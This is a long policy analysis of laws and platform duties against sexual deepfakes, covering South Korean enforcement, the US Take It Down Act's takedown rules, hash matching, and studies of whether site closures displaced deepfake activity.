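Many offenders know their victims. In the Korean judgments, 40.3% of cases involved acquaintances such as former classmates, and another 6.9% involved current or former partners. These shares are probably higher than among offenders in general, because victims who suspect someone have more reason to go to the police and can give them a lead.

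Strangers in closed chat rooms are harder to find, but undercover work can reach them. South Korea's 2024 reforms extended undercover investigations from cases with child victims to cases with adult ones. In the latest crackdown, police began 879 such operations against online sexual abuse of all kinds, more than three times as many as the year before, and caught 877 people. One recent suspect was a police officer in Seoul. Investigators allege that over more than two years he made more than 400 deepfakes of people he knew, and that he distributed deepfakes through Telegram (Jung, 2026, *Police officer arrested over AI-generated sexual deepfakes*).

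Borders are a harder obstacle to overcome. Foreign messaging services and platforms answered 58% of the 26,697 data requests that Korean police sent them, according to The Korea Times' *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* (2026). A Seoul investigator urged the country to join the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty that sets out how states obtain electronic evidence for one another. According to 백 and 박, 81 countries had ratified it by November 2025. South Korea has had an invitation to join since 2023.

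A criminal offence helps investigators even if nobody goes to prison. Police generally need a suspected crime before they can search a phone, order a company to preserve its records or ask another state for help. The UN convention on cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, provides for orders to quickly preserve traffic data, message content and subscriber details. But states often refuse to help when the conduct is lawful in their own country. An American court might well question whether it should help Korean police identify somebody who made an image and showed it to no one.

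**When the offenders are children.** Teenagers made up 80.8% of the 573 deepfake suspects in 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily's *4 out of 5 Suspects in 'Deepfake Sexual Crime' Are Teenagers*, and 16.4% of all suspects were aged 10 to 13. The share of teenagers has since fallen to 59.5%. Korean law does not allow children under 14 to be convicted of a crime, but a family court can order measures such as supervision. Victims are often just as young. Korean schools reported 617 victims between January and early September 2024, and 588 of them were pupils.

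Laws written for adult predators fit teenage offenders badly. A 16-year-old boy who makes a sexual deepfake of a classmate has done something seriously harmful, but few people would want him to serve the five-year minimum for producing CSAM. In practice, the authorities look for lighter measures. When a high-school student in South Chungcheong province made deepfakes of three classmates in May 2026, police booked him without detention under the sexual violence law and his school ordered him to transfer, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Teenager Referred to Prosecutors for Producing and Distributing Deepfake Sexual Crime Content*. The transfer also spares the victims having to change schools.

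Supporters of criminal laws reply that criminalising an act sets a norm, which should matter most for young people. The same Seoul investigator said that many young suspects treated the images as entertainment and told police they had not realised how serious the offence was, though suspects have an obvious reason to say this. 백 and 박 interpret an education ministry survey as showing that teenagers already know such acts are crimes and understand what victims suffer. If so, repeating the rule in class will achieve little. They recommend instead teaching pupils how to respond as bystanders, so that a boy who receives such an image from a friend does not pass it on.

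The norm may have had more effect on victims and police. Before 2015, English victims had to fit their complaints into laws on harassment or malicious communications. A specific offence gives them a recognised complaint and gives police a category to record it under. In the 25 forces that Refuge studied, recorded offences rose by 25.8% in the year to June 2025, the first full year after the wider sharing offence took effect. Some or all of that rise may reflect more abuse rather than greater willingness to report it. A specific offence also doesn't guarantee enforcement. Threats to share images have been a crime since 2021, but officers told some women to come back once the images had been shared, and Refuge's specialist team has yet to support a victim whose abuser was convicted of making a threat.

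**Deterrence.** The evidence that punishment discourages offenders is thin. McGlynn (2025), who gave expert evidence in the Australian case, reports in *Prof McGlynn’s Expert Testimony Key to Landmark Deepfake Abuse Case in Australia* that the judge accepted that civil penalties can, in principle, deter other people. Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence, and 백 and 박 blame weak earlier enforcement in South Korea for convincing offenders that nobody would ever find them. On this view, a seven-year maximum matters less than solving 80% of cases, provided that would-be offenders hear how many are solved.

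South Korea's 26% fall in recorded cases is the most encouraging figure so far, but it reflects complaints and police work as well as offending. Over the same months, the number of deepfake videos awaiting review by the country's media regulator passed 17,000, more than in all of 2025, according to The Korea Herald's *No. of deepfake sex videos up for review exceeds last year's figure* (2026). Fewer offenders could be making more videos each, or more videos could be coming from abroad, where Korean police have little power to act. Convicting an offender also does not remove the copies, which remain online until a platform deletes them.

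## Making platforms remove them within a deadline

For many victims, deleting an image is more urgent than punishing anyone, and deletion can help far more people than the courts do. SWGfL, the charity that runs the UK's Revenge Porn Helpline, estimates that over 369,000 women in the country suffer intimate image abuse each year (cited in Ofcom, 2026). The 25 police forces in Jones's study recorded 5,151 offences in the year to June 2025. Several legislatures now require platforms to remove such images after a valid request, a duty known as notice and takedown.

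### Before the deadline: an experiment on X

Until May 2026, no federal law required American platforms to remove a non-consensual intimate image. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects them from most liability for what users post. Copyright is an exception. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a platform that ignores a valid notice about a copied photograph risks a lawsuit from the copyright owner.

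Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, measured how much this difference mattered. They generated 50 realistic nudes of people who do not exist and posted them on X from ten accounts. Posing as the people shown, they reported 25 images as copyright violations and the other 25 under X's policy on non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 images in the copyright group within 25 hours and temporarily suspended the five accounts that had posted them. It removed none of the images in the nudity group over three weeks and took no action against the accounts that had posted them.

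The audit covered a single platform, and invented people have no friends to send further reports. But a split of 25 to nil is not chance. "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't", Li told Hindi (2026), in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?*

Few victims of sexual deepfakes can use copyright law themselves to get the images removed. Copyright in a photograph normally belongs to whoever took it, so a woman may own the copyright in a selfie that someone fed into an undressing app, but she has no obvious claim to a portrait someone else took. A DMCA notice also requires her full name and address. Victims who use the platforms' own forms often get little help. The 13 survivors interviewed for *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* (Li, Kennon and colleagues, 2025) described forms too narrow for what had happened to them and replies that led to no meaningful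 action.

### Section 3 of the Take It Down Act

The U.S. Congress created a similar duty for intimate images, real or synthetic, in section 3 of the Take It Down Act. Platforms had a year to prepare, and the duty took effect on 19 May 2026.

**Who has to comply.** A "covered platform" is a website, app or online service that serves the public and mainly provides a forum for what users post. A site also qualifies if it regularly publishes non-consensual intimate images as part of its business, even if it chooses the images itself. Congress excluded broadband providers, e-mail, and sites that mostly publish their own material, such as a newspaper with a comments page. Search engines are probably excluded too, since they are not mainly forums. Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, in *TAKE IT DOWN Act how to comply as the FTC begins enforcement*, think the test applies to each service separately. If so,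 a retailer that runs a discussion board might have to comply only for the board.

**What a valid request contains.** The person shown, or someone she authorises, must send a written request that includes a signature, which can be electronic; enough information to find the image; a brief statement that she believes in good faith that it is non-consensual; and contact details. She does not have to prove her identity. According to guidance from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces this part of the Act, she also does not need an account on the platform.

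The platform must remove the image as soon as possible, and within 48 hours of receiving a valid request. If a man posts a deepfake at noon on Monday and the victim finds and reports it at noon on Wednesday, the platform has until noon on Friday, four days after the upload. Li, Zhang and colleagues note that attention to online content peaks within about 30 hours, so most of the audience may have seen the image before the victim reported it.

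**Copies.** Within the same 48 hours, the platform must make "reasonable efforts to identify and remove any known identical copies". Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's guide, calls the meaning of "reasonable efforts" unclear. "Known" could cover only copies that the platform has already noticed, although the FTC tells companies that they must find duplicates and that victims need not report them. "Identical", taken literally, excludes a copy with a caption or a cropped edge. Tech Policy Press' *The TAKE IT DOWN Act is US law* argues that such ambiguities let companies do the minimum. The Act also doesn't require platforms to block an image from being uploaded again later, though the FTC suggests that companies consider doing so.

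A platform that fails to "reasonably comply" faces a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation. If each ignored request counts as one violation, a platform that ignored 100 would risk about $5.3 million. Under the FTC's general statute, each day of a continuing failure can also count as a separate violation. Non-profit organisations, which the FTC usually cannot pursue, are liable too. Only the FTC can enforce section 3, so a victim whose request goes unanswered can complain to the agency but cannot sue the platform under this section.

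The takedown duty also covers more images than the crime does. Section 3 omits the conditions about public concern and voluntary exposure that limit the offence for images of adults. It covers any intimate image that shows the person making the request and was posted online without her consent.

### How a platform recognises a copy

Hash matching automates the search for copies of a picture among millions of uploads, which moderators couldn't do by hand. It compares short numerical fingerprints, called hashes. An ordinary cryptographic hash finds only exact copies of a file, because changing one pixel produces a completely different hash. Small changes to a picture have little effect on its perceptual hash, so this type can also find slightly altered copies.

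A toy version shrinks the picture to a grid of four squares by four. It writes 1 for each square lighter than the picture's average and 0 for the rest, which gives a fingerprint of 16 bits:

| Picture | Fingerprint |
|---|---|
| Image the victim reported | 1011 0010 1110 0101 |
| Copy with a caption across it | 1001 0110 1010 0101 |

The two fingerprints differ in the third, sixth and tenth bits. The platform sets a threshold and treats an upload as a match if its fingerprint differs from the reported image's by that many bits or fewer. Suppose four pictures arrive: a recompressed copy that differs by one bit, the captioned copy (three bits), a tightly cropped copy (six bits) and an unrelated holiday photograph (five bits).

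| Threshold | Copies found | Copies missed | Holiday photograph | Chance that a random fingerprint matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 1 | 2 | No match | 0.2% |
| 4 bits | 2 | 1 | No match | 3.8% |
| 6 bits | 3 | 0 | False match | 22.7% |

Raising the threshold finds more altered copies but also produces more false matches. The last column shows the share of all 65,536 possible 16-bit fingerprints that fall within the threshold.

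Real systems use much longer fingerprints, which makes the trade-off less severe. PDQ, an open-source method from Meta, produces 256-bit fingerprints, and users commonly count two images as a match if their fingerprints differ in no more than about 31 bits. Two random fingerprints of that length differ in 128 bits on average and almost never in so few as 31. But two real photographs with similar composition can have similar fingerprints.

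Li, Zhang and colleagues warn that people can edit an image and upload it again past the filter, while Orrick recommends perceptual hashing because it can detect altered copies. Both are right, depending on the edit. Recompression or a small caption usually leaves the picture's fingerprint close enough to the original's to count as a match, while a tight crop may not. A man whose sexual deepfake is removed can also put the same portrait through an undressing app again. No matching threshold solves this problem, because the new picture's fingerprint is not in any database.

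A match also shows only that two pictures are alike. For CSAM that is nearly enough to justify removal, because the material is unlawful wherever it appears. But an intimate picture of an adult may be lawful when she posts it herself and unlawful when a former partner does, so someone still has to judge whether she consented to that particular post.

**Shared databases.** StopNCII, which SWGfL runs, lets an adult make the fingerprint on her own phone or computer, so the picture never leaves the device. StopNCII passes the fingerprint to participating companies, which check uploads against it. A woman whose former partner is threatening to post an image can therefore act before he does. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit, runs a similar service for images of people under 18. That service, Take It Down, predates the Act of the same name and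 is separate from it.

Both services work only on platforms that take part, and the victim needs a copy of the image. Someone who has only heard from a friend that a deepfake of her exists may not have one, unlike someone who once sent a photograph to a partner. The FTC encourages platforms to help fill this gap by contributing the fingerprints of images they have removed.

### Britain, Australia and the European Union

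Britain has gone further than the United States in expecting platforms to look for known images without waiting for a complaint. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) of 18 May recommended hash matching against a database at least as good as StopNCII's. The measure came into force on 30 September. It applies to services with a medium or high risk of intimate image abuse, including small ones if the risk is high enough, and to search engines that keep returning known images, according to the UK government's *Explanatory memorandum draft amendments to the illegal content codes of practice*. A company may use another method if it can prove the method works equally well. Fines can reach 10% of global annual revenue.

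In a statement on 1 June, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), a minister said that the aim was to prevent repeat uploads at scale "rather than relying on case-by-case takedown". But Britain has also legislated for a 48-hour takedown rule, and Ofcom plans to consult by the end of 2026 on how its codes should reflect it. The two duties complement each other, since hash matching stops images that somebody has already reported and takedown deals with those reported for the first time.

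In Australia, the victim complains to eSafety, whose staff can then send a formal removal notice to the platform, the hosting company or the person who posted the image. The recipient normally has 24 hours to comply, half the American limit, but that period begins only when eSafety issues the notice. Because an official reviews the complaint first, a malicious request is less likely to succeed. The system's weakness is that it depends on the regulator's capacity and on whether the recipient fears an Australian court, which Anthony Rotondo at first did not.

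The European Union's Digital Services Act covers all illegal content and sets no fixed deadline for removing it. Anyone can notify a hosting service of an item they think is illegal, giving its exact location and their reasons. If the illegality is clear from the notice, the service counts as knowing about the item and loses its immunity unless it acts "expeditiously". The service must also tell the uploader why it removed something, and larger platforms must offer an appeal.

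| | United States | United Kingdom | Australia | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the duty | A request from the person shown or her representative | The risk on the service, and reports of images | A notice from eSafety | A notice from anyone |
| Time limit | 48 hours | 48 hours, with Ofcom's codes still to follow | 24 hours, unless eSafety allows longer | None fixed |
| Copies | Reasonable efforts to remove known identical ones | Hash matching or an equally effective method | Material that the notice identifies | No general duty to search |
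| Maximum penalty | $53,088 per violation | 10% of global revenue | A civil penalty for each breach | 6% of global turnover |

The percentages matter because a fixed penalty per violation affects small and large companies very differently. A small forum could go bankrupt over a few dozen neglected requests, while a company with revenue of $100 billion would have to commit almost 190,000 violations for its American penalties to match the British maximum.

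In Britain, Ofcom opened a programme on 9 September to check compliance, concentrating on pornography and messaging services. By late October it had contacted 25 high-risk services and was investigating the providers of two adult sites, which it did not name, according to Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026). Several of the 25 were adopting StopNCII's system. Several services had instead blocked visitors from the UK, which keeps the images from most British viewers but leaves them online for everyone else.

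### How much do platforms remove now?

The X audit predates the American and British deadlines, and no comparable test of removals under section 3 appears to have been published since. The closest is Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*, which checked the reporting forms of 16 apps and platforms three times between 12 and 19 May 2026. A working form is the first thing the Act requires, but X already had one in 2024, so having a form doesn't show that a platform removes the images people report.

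Without figures on how many removal requests platforms receive, how many they grant and how long they take, outsiders can't tell whether platforms are ignoring victims, deleting lawful pictures or both. Congress did not require platforms to publish these figures. On the day the deadline arrived, Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* urged companies to add them to their regular transparency reports.

Organisations that report images on victims' behalf have given more encouraging figures. The Revenge Porn Helpline has for years put its removal rate at over 90%, and eSafety has also described most of its removal efforts as successful. Their staff know whom to contact and how to word a request, so a victim acting alone would probably have less success. Even if each image has a 90% chance of removal, a victim with 20 copies online will still have two left on average. If the removals are independent, all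 20 will disappear only about one time in eight.

The remaining copies are probably on sites that ignore removal requests. Li criticizes the American law for leaving survivors "searching for their own abusive content", reporting it and starting again when it reappears on another site. Hash databases reduce that work on the platforms that use them. A removal rate also doesn't measure the total number of images, which *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) examines.

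### What the FTC has done

Before the compliance deadline, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson sent letters on 11 May 2026 reminding 15 large companies, including Alphabet, Meta, TikTok and X, of what they would have to do. On 19 May the FTC (2026) opened a website, TakeItDown.ftc.gov, where people can report platforms that miss the removal deadline or offer no way to request removal.

A day later, the FTC sent warnings to 12 companies that run undressing apps. The FTC (2026) wrote that it had "reason to believe" each was a covered platform without a removal process, and asked for a reply within 48 hours. It did not formally find that any of them had broken the law. The letters still have some legal value. To win civil penalties for breach of a rule, the FTC must show that a company knew, or should have known, that its conduct was forbidden, and a company that received a letter will find it hard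 to claim it didn't know.

Section 3 is poorly suited to undressing apps. An app that returns a picture only to the customer who ordered it may not be a forum for users' posts, and may not have "published" anything. Even if the FTC showed that Section 3 applied, the remedy would be a removal form on a site whose business is making the images, and a victim could use it only if she knew that somebody had put her photograph through that app.

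In September the FTC published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which advises people whose requests had failed. As of early December, the agency does not appear to have announced a lawsuit or penalty against any platform under section 3. The duty began less than seven months earlier, and the FTC usually investigates in private for longer, so the absence of a case is weak evidence of neglect. Even before section 3, the FTC could use its general authority over unfair business practices, as it did in 2018 when it sued a company called Emp Media for disclosing people's intimate images without consent. Section 3 adds a specific deadline and a penalty for missing it.

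### False requests and over-removal

The American scheme requires very little of the person making a request. Someone could claim to be the woman in a picture, or to represent her, to get a rival performer's lawful work or an embarrassing news photograph taken down. The DMCA requires a complainant to declare under penalty of perjury that she is entitled to act for the copyright owner, and anyone who knowingly misrepresents an infringement can be liable for damages. The uploader can also send a counter-notice to have the material restored. Section 3 has none of these safeguards.

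Removal requests should be easy to make because victims are often frightened, usually in a hurry, and sometimes children. A woman who must send her passport to the site hosting her deepfake may decide not to ask. Victims would also find it hard to prove that they never consented. These are good reasons not to demand proof at the start, but they don't explain why Congress gave the uploader no way to object afterwards. A platform could remove the picture first and consider the objection later, with little harm to a genuine victim.

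Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, calls the law "a weapon of mass censorship" but accepts that the harm it addresses is serious. The main concern is platforms' incentives. A platform that removes an image in good faith because it appears unlawful is immune from claims over the removal, even if the image turns out to be lawful. But a platform that leaves up an unlawful image risks a penalty of up to $53,088. If a moderator sees a 1% chance that refusing a doubtful request will lead to the maximum penalty, the expected cost of refusing is about $531. Few individual posts are worth that much to a platform, and investigating the request also costs money.

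Defenders of the Act can answer that it penalises only a failure to comply "reasonably", and that the duty covers only intimate images. A politician cannot use it to remove an ordinary clothed photograph, however unflattering. Wrongly removing a lawful picture is also less serious than leaving up an unlawful one, because a platform can restore a picture but cannot make people forget it. This favours fast removal in most cases, but adult performers can lose income each time a platform wrongly removes their work, and a reporter's evidence of abuse can disappear during a news story. Li, whose audit makes the best case for legal pressure, also worries about what else platforms will remove.

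The duty to remove copies makes such mistakes worse, since one wrongly granted request can delete the same picture from many accounts, including those of people who had permission to post it. The Techdirt article questions whether this part of the Act is constitutional. A legislature can limit the damage without abandoning takedown. The European rules require platforms to give reasons for a removal and to suspend people who frequently submit plainly unfounded notices.

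### Who enforces, and against whom

Only the FTC can enforce section 3, so its choice of targets matters a great deal. President Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he intended to use the bill for himself too, saying that nobody was treated worse online. Critics fear that an agency led by his appointees will pursue platforms he dislikes and overlook friendly ones.

The evidence so far doesn't support this. Ferguson sent his letters to most of the large platforms, including X, whose owner, Elon Musk, was a major donor to Trump's 2024 campaign and whose chatbot Grok has led to investigations in several countries. But a letter carries no penalty, and the FTC's choice of whom to sue will be stronger evidence. If the agency published the number of complaints it receives about each company, outsiders could see whether its cases match the complaints. Letting victims or state attorneys general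 sue would be a stronger safeguard, though it would also give platforms more reason to remove anything doubtful.

**Encrypted services.** On a service with end-to-end encryption, only the sender and recipients can read a message. Congress exempted e-mail from section 3 but not encrypted messaging, and the FTC's guidance lists messaging among the services covered. Critics object that a company cannot find and delete pictures it cannot see, and that it might weaken its encryption to avoid penalties.

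The Act's wording offers encrypted services some protection. A request must concern an image "published on the covered platform", which arguably excludes a private message between two people. The platform only has to make reasonable efforts to remove copies it knows about. A recipient can also report a message from within the app, which sends the company a readable copy without weakening anyone else's encryption. But none of this exempts encrypted services, and a cautious company has to guess how the FTC will interpret the text.

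An app could technically check a picture's fingerprint on the user's own phone before encrypting it. Privacy advocates oppose this because the same software could search for anything a government added to the list. Britain's Online Safety Act does not let Ofcom recommend automated scanning of private communications in its codes, so the regulator's hash-matching measure covers only what users share publicly, even though it has named messaging services as a priority. As a result, these duties largely do not reach men who trade deepfakes in a private encrypted group unless a member reports the others.

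## Did the laws reduce the images or move them elsewhere?

Legislatures usually want people to make and post fewer sexual deepfakes, as well as to have existing ones removed. A platform can remove every image that victims report while the number of new ones keeps rising. It is hard to tell whether a law has reduced the total, because activity that stops on one site may continue on another, which researchers call displacement.

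To tell whether closing a site reduced deepfakes or moved them, an investigator has to know how many the site was receiving, how many other sites received afterwards, and how many those sites would have received anyway. Suppose the closed site was receiving 1,000 new deepfakes a week. If other sites then receive 1,000 more a week than they otherwise would have, the activity has moved and the total is unchanged. If they receive only 400 more, the total has fallen by 600. If they receive 1,500 more, something besides the closure must be adding to the total. Even a closure that moves all the activity elsewhere can help a particular victim, if nobody reposts her image on another site.

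### The vote and the closure of spring 2025

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, by Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro of Princeton University, is the most careful attempt to measure this. The U.S. House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April 2025, and President Trump had already indicated that he would sign it. The site MrDeepFakes closed a week later, on 5 May. The researchers treated the vote and the closure as one event and looked at what happened on three other sites.

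Nobody has shown that the vote caused the closure. The site's closing notice, quoted in 404 Media's *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet*, ruled out a relaunch but did not explain why the provider had withdrawn. The provider may have been reacting to the bill. But *Der Spiegel* had also reported in January that it had identified the person behind the site, so Congress was not the only source of pressure.

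Website A, which the researchers left unnamed to avoid sending it visitors, is a forum with 2.7 million registered users and a section for deepfakes, mainly of well-known people. On Website B, also unnamed, users upload sexual images and choose the category themselves. On the third site, 4chan's Adult Requests board, people ask strangers to find or make sexual images. In a random sample of 1,000 opening posts from that board, 86.1% asked for a sexual deepfake. Most seemed to concern private individuals, often described as girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates.

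The researchers counted posts each week from November 2024 to September 2025, including 23 weeks after the vote. A simple before-and-after comparison would have mistaken the general growth of a site for an effect of the event. They used a synthetic control instead, which is a weighted average of other sections of the same site, in this case sections for other kinds of pornography. A program chooses the weights, none of them negative and all adding up to 1, so that the average follows the deepfake section as closely as possible before the event. Afterwards:

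weekly gap = posts in the deepfake section − weighted average of posts in the comparison sections

Here is a toy example with two comparison sections, each weighted at one half:

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4, after the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison section X | 80 | 100 | 120 | 140 |
| Comparison section Y | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Synthetic control | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 |
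| Deepfake section | 100 | 110 | 120 | 180 |

The deepfake section grew by 60 posts in the fourth week, but the synthetic control grew by 10, so the estimated effect is 50.

A gap could also arise by chance, so the researchers ran placebo tests, repeating the calculation for each comparison section as if the event had targeted it. For each section, they divided the average squared gap after the event by the average squared gap before it, then ranked the results. If the deepfake section ranks first of 27, a change that extreme would occur by chance about one time in 27, which gives a p-value of 0.037.

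| Site and section | What they counted | Average weekly gap | Rank | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737.1 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111.2 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +102.7 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11.1 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17.0 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
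| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −64.8 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, Adult Requests | Posts | +3,294.2 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |

The gap on Website A adds up to about 17,000 extra posts over the 23 weeks, in a section that received 75,297 during the whole study. The 4chan result is weaker than it looks, because the test ranks only ten boards and its p-value therefore cannot fall below 0.1. No change on 4chan, however large, could have met the usual threshold of 0.05.

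### Other explanations for the rise

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the vote and the closure mostly moved activity between sites. Their figures are good evidence that posting on these three sites did not collapse, but weaker evidence that the vote and the closure caused the increase or that the new posts came from somewhere else.

On Website A, posts began to diverge from the synthetic control in mid-March, about six weeks before the vote and while MrDeepFakes was still open. When the researchers moved the assumed date of the event back to 16 March, the average gap barely changed, at 762.7 posts a week, but the ratio used in the placebo test rose from 79.1 to 634.9, so the earlier date fits the data better. Users may have been anticipating the American law, but 16 March was also a British deadline for platforms to assess their risks from illegal content, and the method cannot separate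 these two explanations. It also cannot separate the effect of the vote from that of the closure of MrDeepFakes, because the two events were a week apart.

4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April and came back three days before the vote, so some of the later requests there may have been a backlog from the outage.

The choice of comparison sections matters more. They contain other pornography, and image generators were becoming easier to use that spring, as the reports about Grok in May 2025 showed. If AI images were increasing because the tools were easier to use, the comparison sections would not have grown with them, and the estimated effect of the vote would have included that growth. The law could also have slowed an increase that would otherwise have been larger.

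Website B gives some support to this explanation. Its "Fakes" category, for images altered to look like somebody else, is the closest match to sexual deepfakes, and it showed no significant change. The increase was in the recently added "AI-generated" category, which is defined by the tool used and not by who appears in the picture. The researchers also acknowledge that users may have changed how they labelled their posts, for example by avoiding "Celebrities".

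Migration alone also can't easily explain the size of the increase. MrDeepFakes had 48,734 posts from 1,880 contributors over about seven years, or roughly 134 posts a week. Website A's gap was more than five times that. The comparison is rough, since MrDeepFakes specialised in videos, which take more work than still images, and was probably busier in its last years. But unless former MrDeepFakes members became far more prolific, most of the new posts on Website A must have come from other people. The researchers could not check this because they did not follow individual accounts from one site to another.

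Counts of posts and contributors also don't measure how many people saw the images. MrDeepFakes had been the top search result for sexual deepfakes of celebrities, and people who found it by searching may not have joined a forum with hidden sections after it closed. The closure could therefore have reduced the number of people who saw a given victim's image even as the number of posts rose.

The data end on 30 September 2025, before anybody had been convicted under the Act and almost eight months before the removal duty took effect. The study therefore covers what happened when Congress announced a ban and one large site disappeared, but it can't show the effect of the removal duty. That duty may have little effect on Website A anyway, because the site has no procedure for removing content and its registration and hosting records point to Belize.

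### Why a forum is easy to rebuild

Medeiros and colleagues studied a different 4chan board, and their findings help explain why closing one site may achieve little. They counted 17,702 requests for images but could match only 62 to a reply that supplied one. Their software missed some replies, but too few to account for the difference. Requests are therefore a much better measure of demand than of images, so the 3,294 extra posts a week on Adult Requests may not reflect a similar rise in images.

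People whose requests go unanswered have a reason to learn to make the images themselves. Three-quarters of the requests for tools and guides were about making images independently. The members who taught newcomers wrote only 1.3% of the posts, and they kept their guides and files outside 4chan. When a thread fills up, members start another and post the same links. They can do that just as easily on a different board or site.

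Pressure on one supplier did seem to send people to others. In May 2025 Civitai, a large public store of adapted models, removed those depicting real people, and mentions of tools on 4chan rose briefly in July and August. Medeiros and colleagues suggest this rise reflects displacement, but their data start in June, so they don't show how common such mentions were before the ban.

Cutting off payments would not stop everyone either. In *4chan as origin point for dissemination of non consensual intimate imagery*, Leonie Oehmig, an analyst at the think tank ISD, found users addressing the people who make the images as "sir" or "master". She thinks this admiration is one reason they make them.

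Members knew about the new law, and many dismissed it. In October 2025 one asked whether the police had arrested anybody for posting, and another answered no. Others adjusted to it. Long-standing members wrote 8% of all posts but about a third of those mentioning one encrypted messaging app, and one of them said the law did not technically cover sharing in private groups there. A move to private groups would look like a reduction to anyone counting public posts, so public data can understate displacement as well as overstate it.

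### What happened after FOSTA

The closest precedent is FOSTA, a 2018 American law that made websites liable for promoting prostitution or knowingly assisting sex trafficking. As with MrDeepFakes, closures followed soon after a vote. Congress passed the law on 21 March, Craigslist removed its personal ads two days later, and the Department of Justice seized Backpage, the largest site for commercial sex advertising, on 6 April. *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns* (Zeng, Smith and Danaher, 2022) studied what happened next.

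The number of advertisements recovered within months. *More Evidence that FOSTA Benefited No One* (Goldman, 2022), which summarizes the findings, reports that they were spread over more sites than before and that the market had moved mostly to offshore sites that could still reach American customers. Zeng and colleagues also found no effects on prostitution arrests or violence against women.

That study supports the displacement argument better than the deepfake study does, because it follows a market as well as individual sites and includes offline outcomes. An equivalent for deepfakes would be to survey victims with the same questions before and after a law. The comparison with sex advertising is imperfect because advertisers need customers to find them, which gives them a strong reason to move but limits how far they can hide. People who post deepfakes for praise have less to lose by stopping,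 but they can also continue in a private group because they don't need to attract customers.

When several technology companies withdrew service from the harassment forum Kiwi Farms in late 2022, the site was unreliable for some weeks, then recovered as the campaign against it lost momentum. MrDeepFakes closed permanently, possibly because it lost its data as well as its provider. But it had opened within a week of Reddit's 2018 ban on the original deepfake forum.

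### Measurements since the removal duty began

Two recent counts could serve as a baseline for judging the removal duty. *Internet Infrastructure Services Empower Deepfake Abuse, New Study Finds* (Cole, 2026) reports that researchers including Hany Farid and Sophie Nightingale checked 400 web addresses in February and March 2026 and found 88 sites actively hosting non-consensual intimate images. Many of the sites used the same few infrastructure suppliers, above all Cloudflare. For ISD's *High risk small platforms*, analysts used keywords related to synthetic images to collect 7,616 English-language posts from 4chan between December 2025 and early March 2026. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of either count since 19 May.

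*4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn*, published by Open Measures in September 2026, is the closest thing to a later measurement. After 4chan abruptly closed its Adult Requests board in May, analysts searched the site's Technology board for 41 terms connected with AI image-making and found more than 36,000 posts between 20 May and 8 September. Discussion increased in late June and peaked in early August, and some users said they wanted to make sexual deepfakes.

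This looks like displacement from sharing images to making them in private, but the evidence is weak. Many of the posts were about harmless uses, the published count begins only after the board had closed, and there is no comparison group. The volume is also fairly small, at about 320 posts a day, compared with an average of almost 1,500 a day on Adult Requests during the Princeton study. Even if former users of the closed board wrote all 36,000 posts, those posts would replace only about a fifth of its traffic. The rest may have stopped, or moved somewhere that Open Measures did not search.

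It is also unclear why 4chan closed the board. The removal duty took effect that month, but the site was under British pressure too. *4chan Sends Hilarious, Hamster-Filled Reminder* (Brown, 2026) reports that Ofcom had fined 4chan £520,000 in March for failing to check users' ages and for other breaches, and that 4chan responded with mockery.

Two later closures would make better tests, because law enforcement plainly caused them. In June 2026 American authorities seized domain names under the Take It Down Act for the first time. The site they targeted had about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos depicting 14,000 people, with 200,000 user accounts and 4 million views a month. French police arrested an alleged administrator in Nice, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). In September the Manhattan district attorney seized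 the domain names of 12 more sites, which hosted videos of over 1,200 people, according to Greig's *Manhattan DA takes down 12 AI deepfake porn sites* (2026).

Seizing a domain name cuts off a site's address but does not by itself delete the files, so an operator who is still free can reopen the site under another name. The arrest in Nice makes that less likely in the French case. Researchers could apply the Princeton method to the weeks after each seizure. For the June seizure, they would have to account for the removal duty and the closure of Adult Requests, which both came only a few weeks earlier.

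## Banning apps built to undress people

Closing a site that hosts sexual deepfakes doesn't stop the apps that make them. Several governments have therefore targeted the apps, mostly through purpose bans, which prohibit tools designed, marketed or intended to produce a forbidden image. Capability bans cover any tool that can produce one. Minnesota has a capability ban, which a judge has let the state enforce while xAI challenges it, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). The European Union's ban also extends to tools without that purpose.

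### Proving what an app is for

A photo editor and an undressing app may run the same model, so inspecting the software does little to show what an app is for. Prosecutors have to infer its purpose from how the operator presents and sells it. An operator who wants customers has to say what the app does, which gives prosecutors evidence of that purpose.

| Evidence | What suggests an undressing app | Why it may not be enough |
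|---|---|---|
| Name | It promises to undress people | The operator can rename the app in a day |
| Advertising | Before-and-after pictures, slogans about crushes or former girlfriends | Paid promoters may have written it |
| Default settings | The app opens in a nude mode | The operator can change the default after a complaint |
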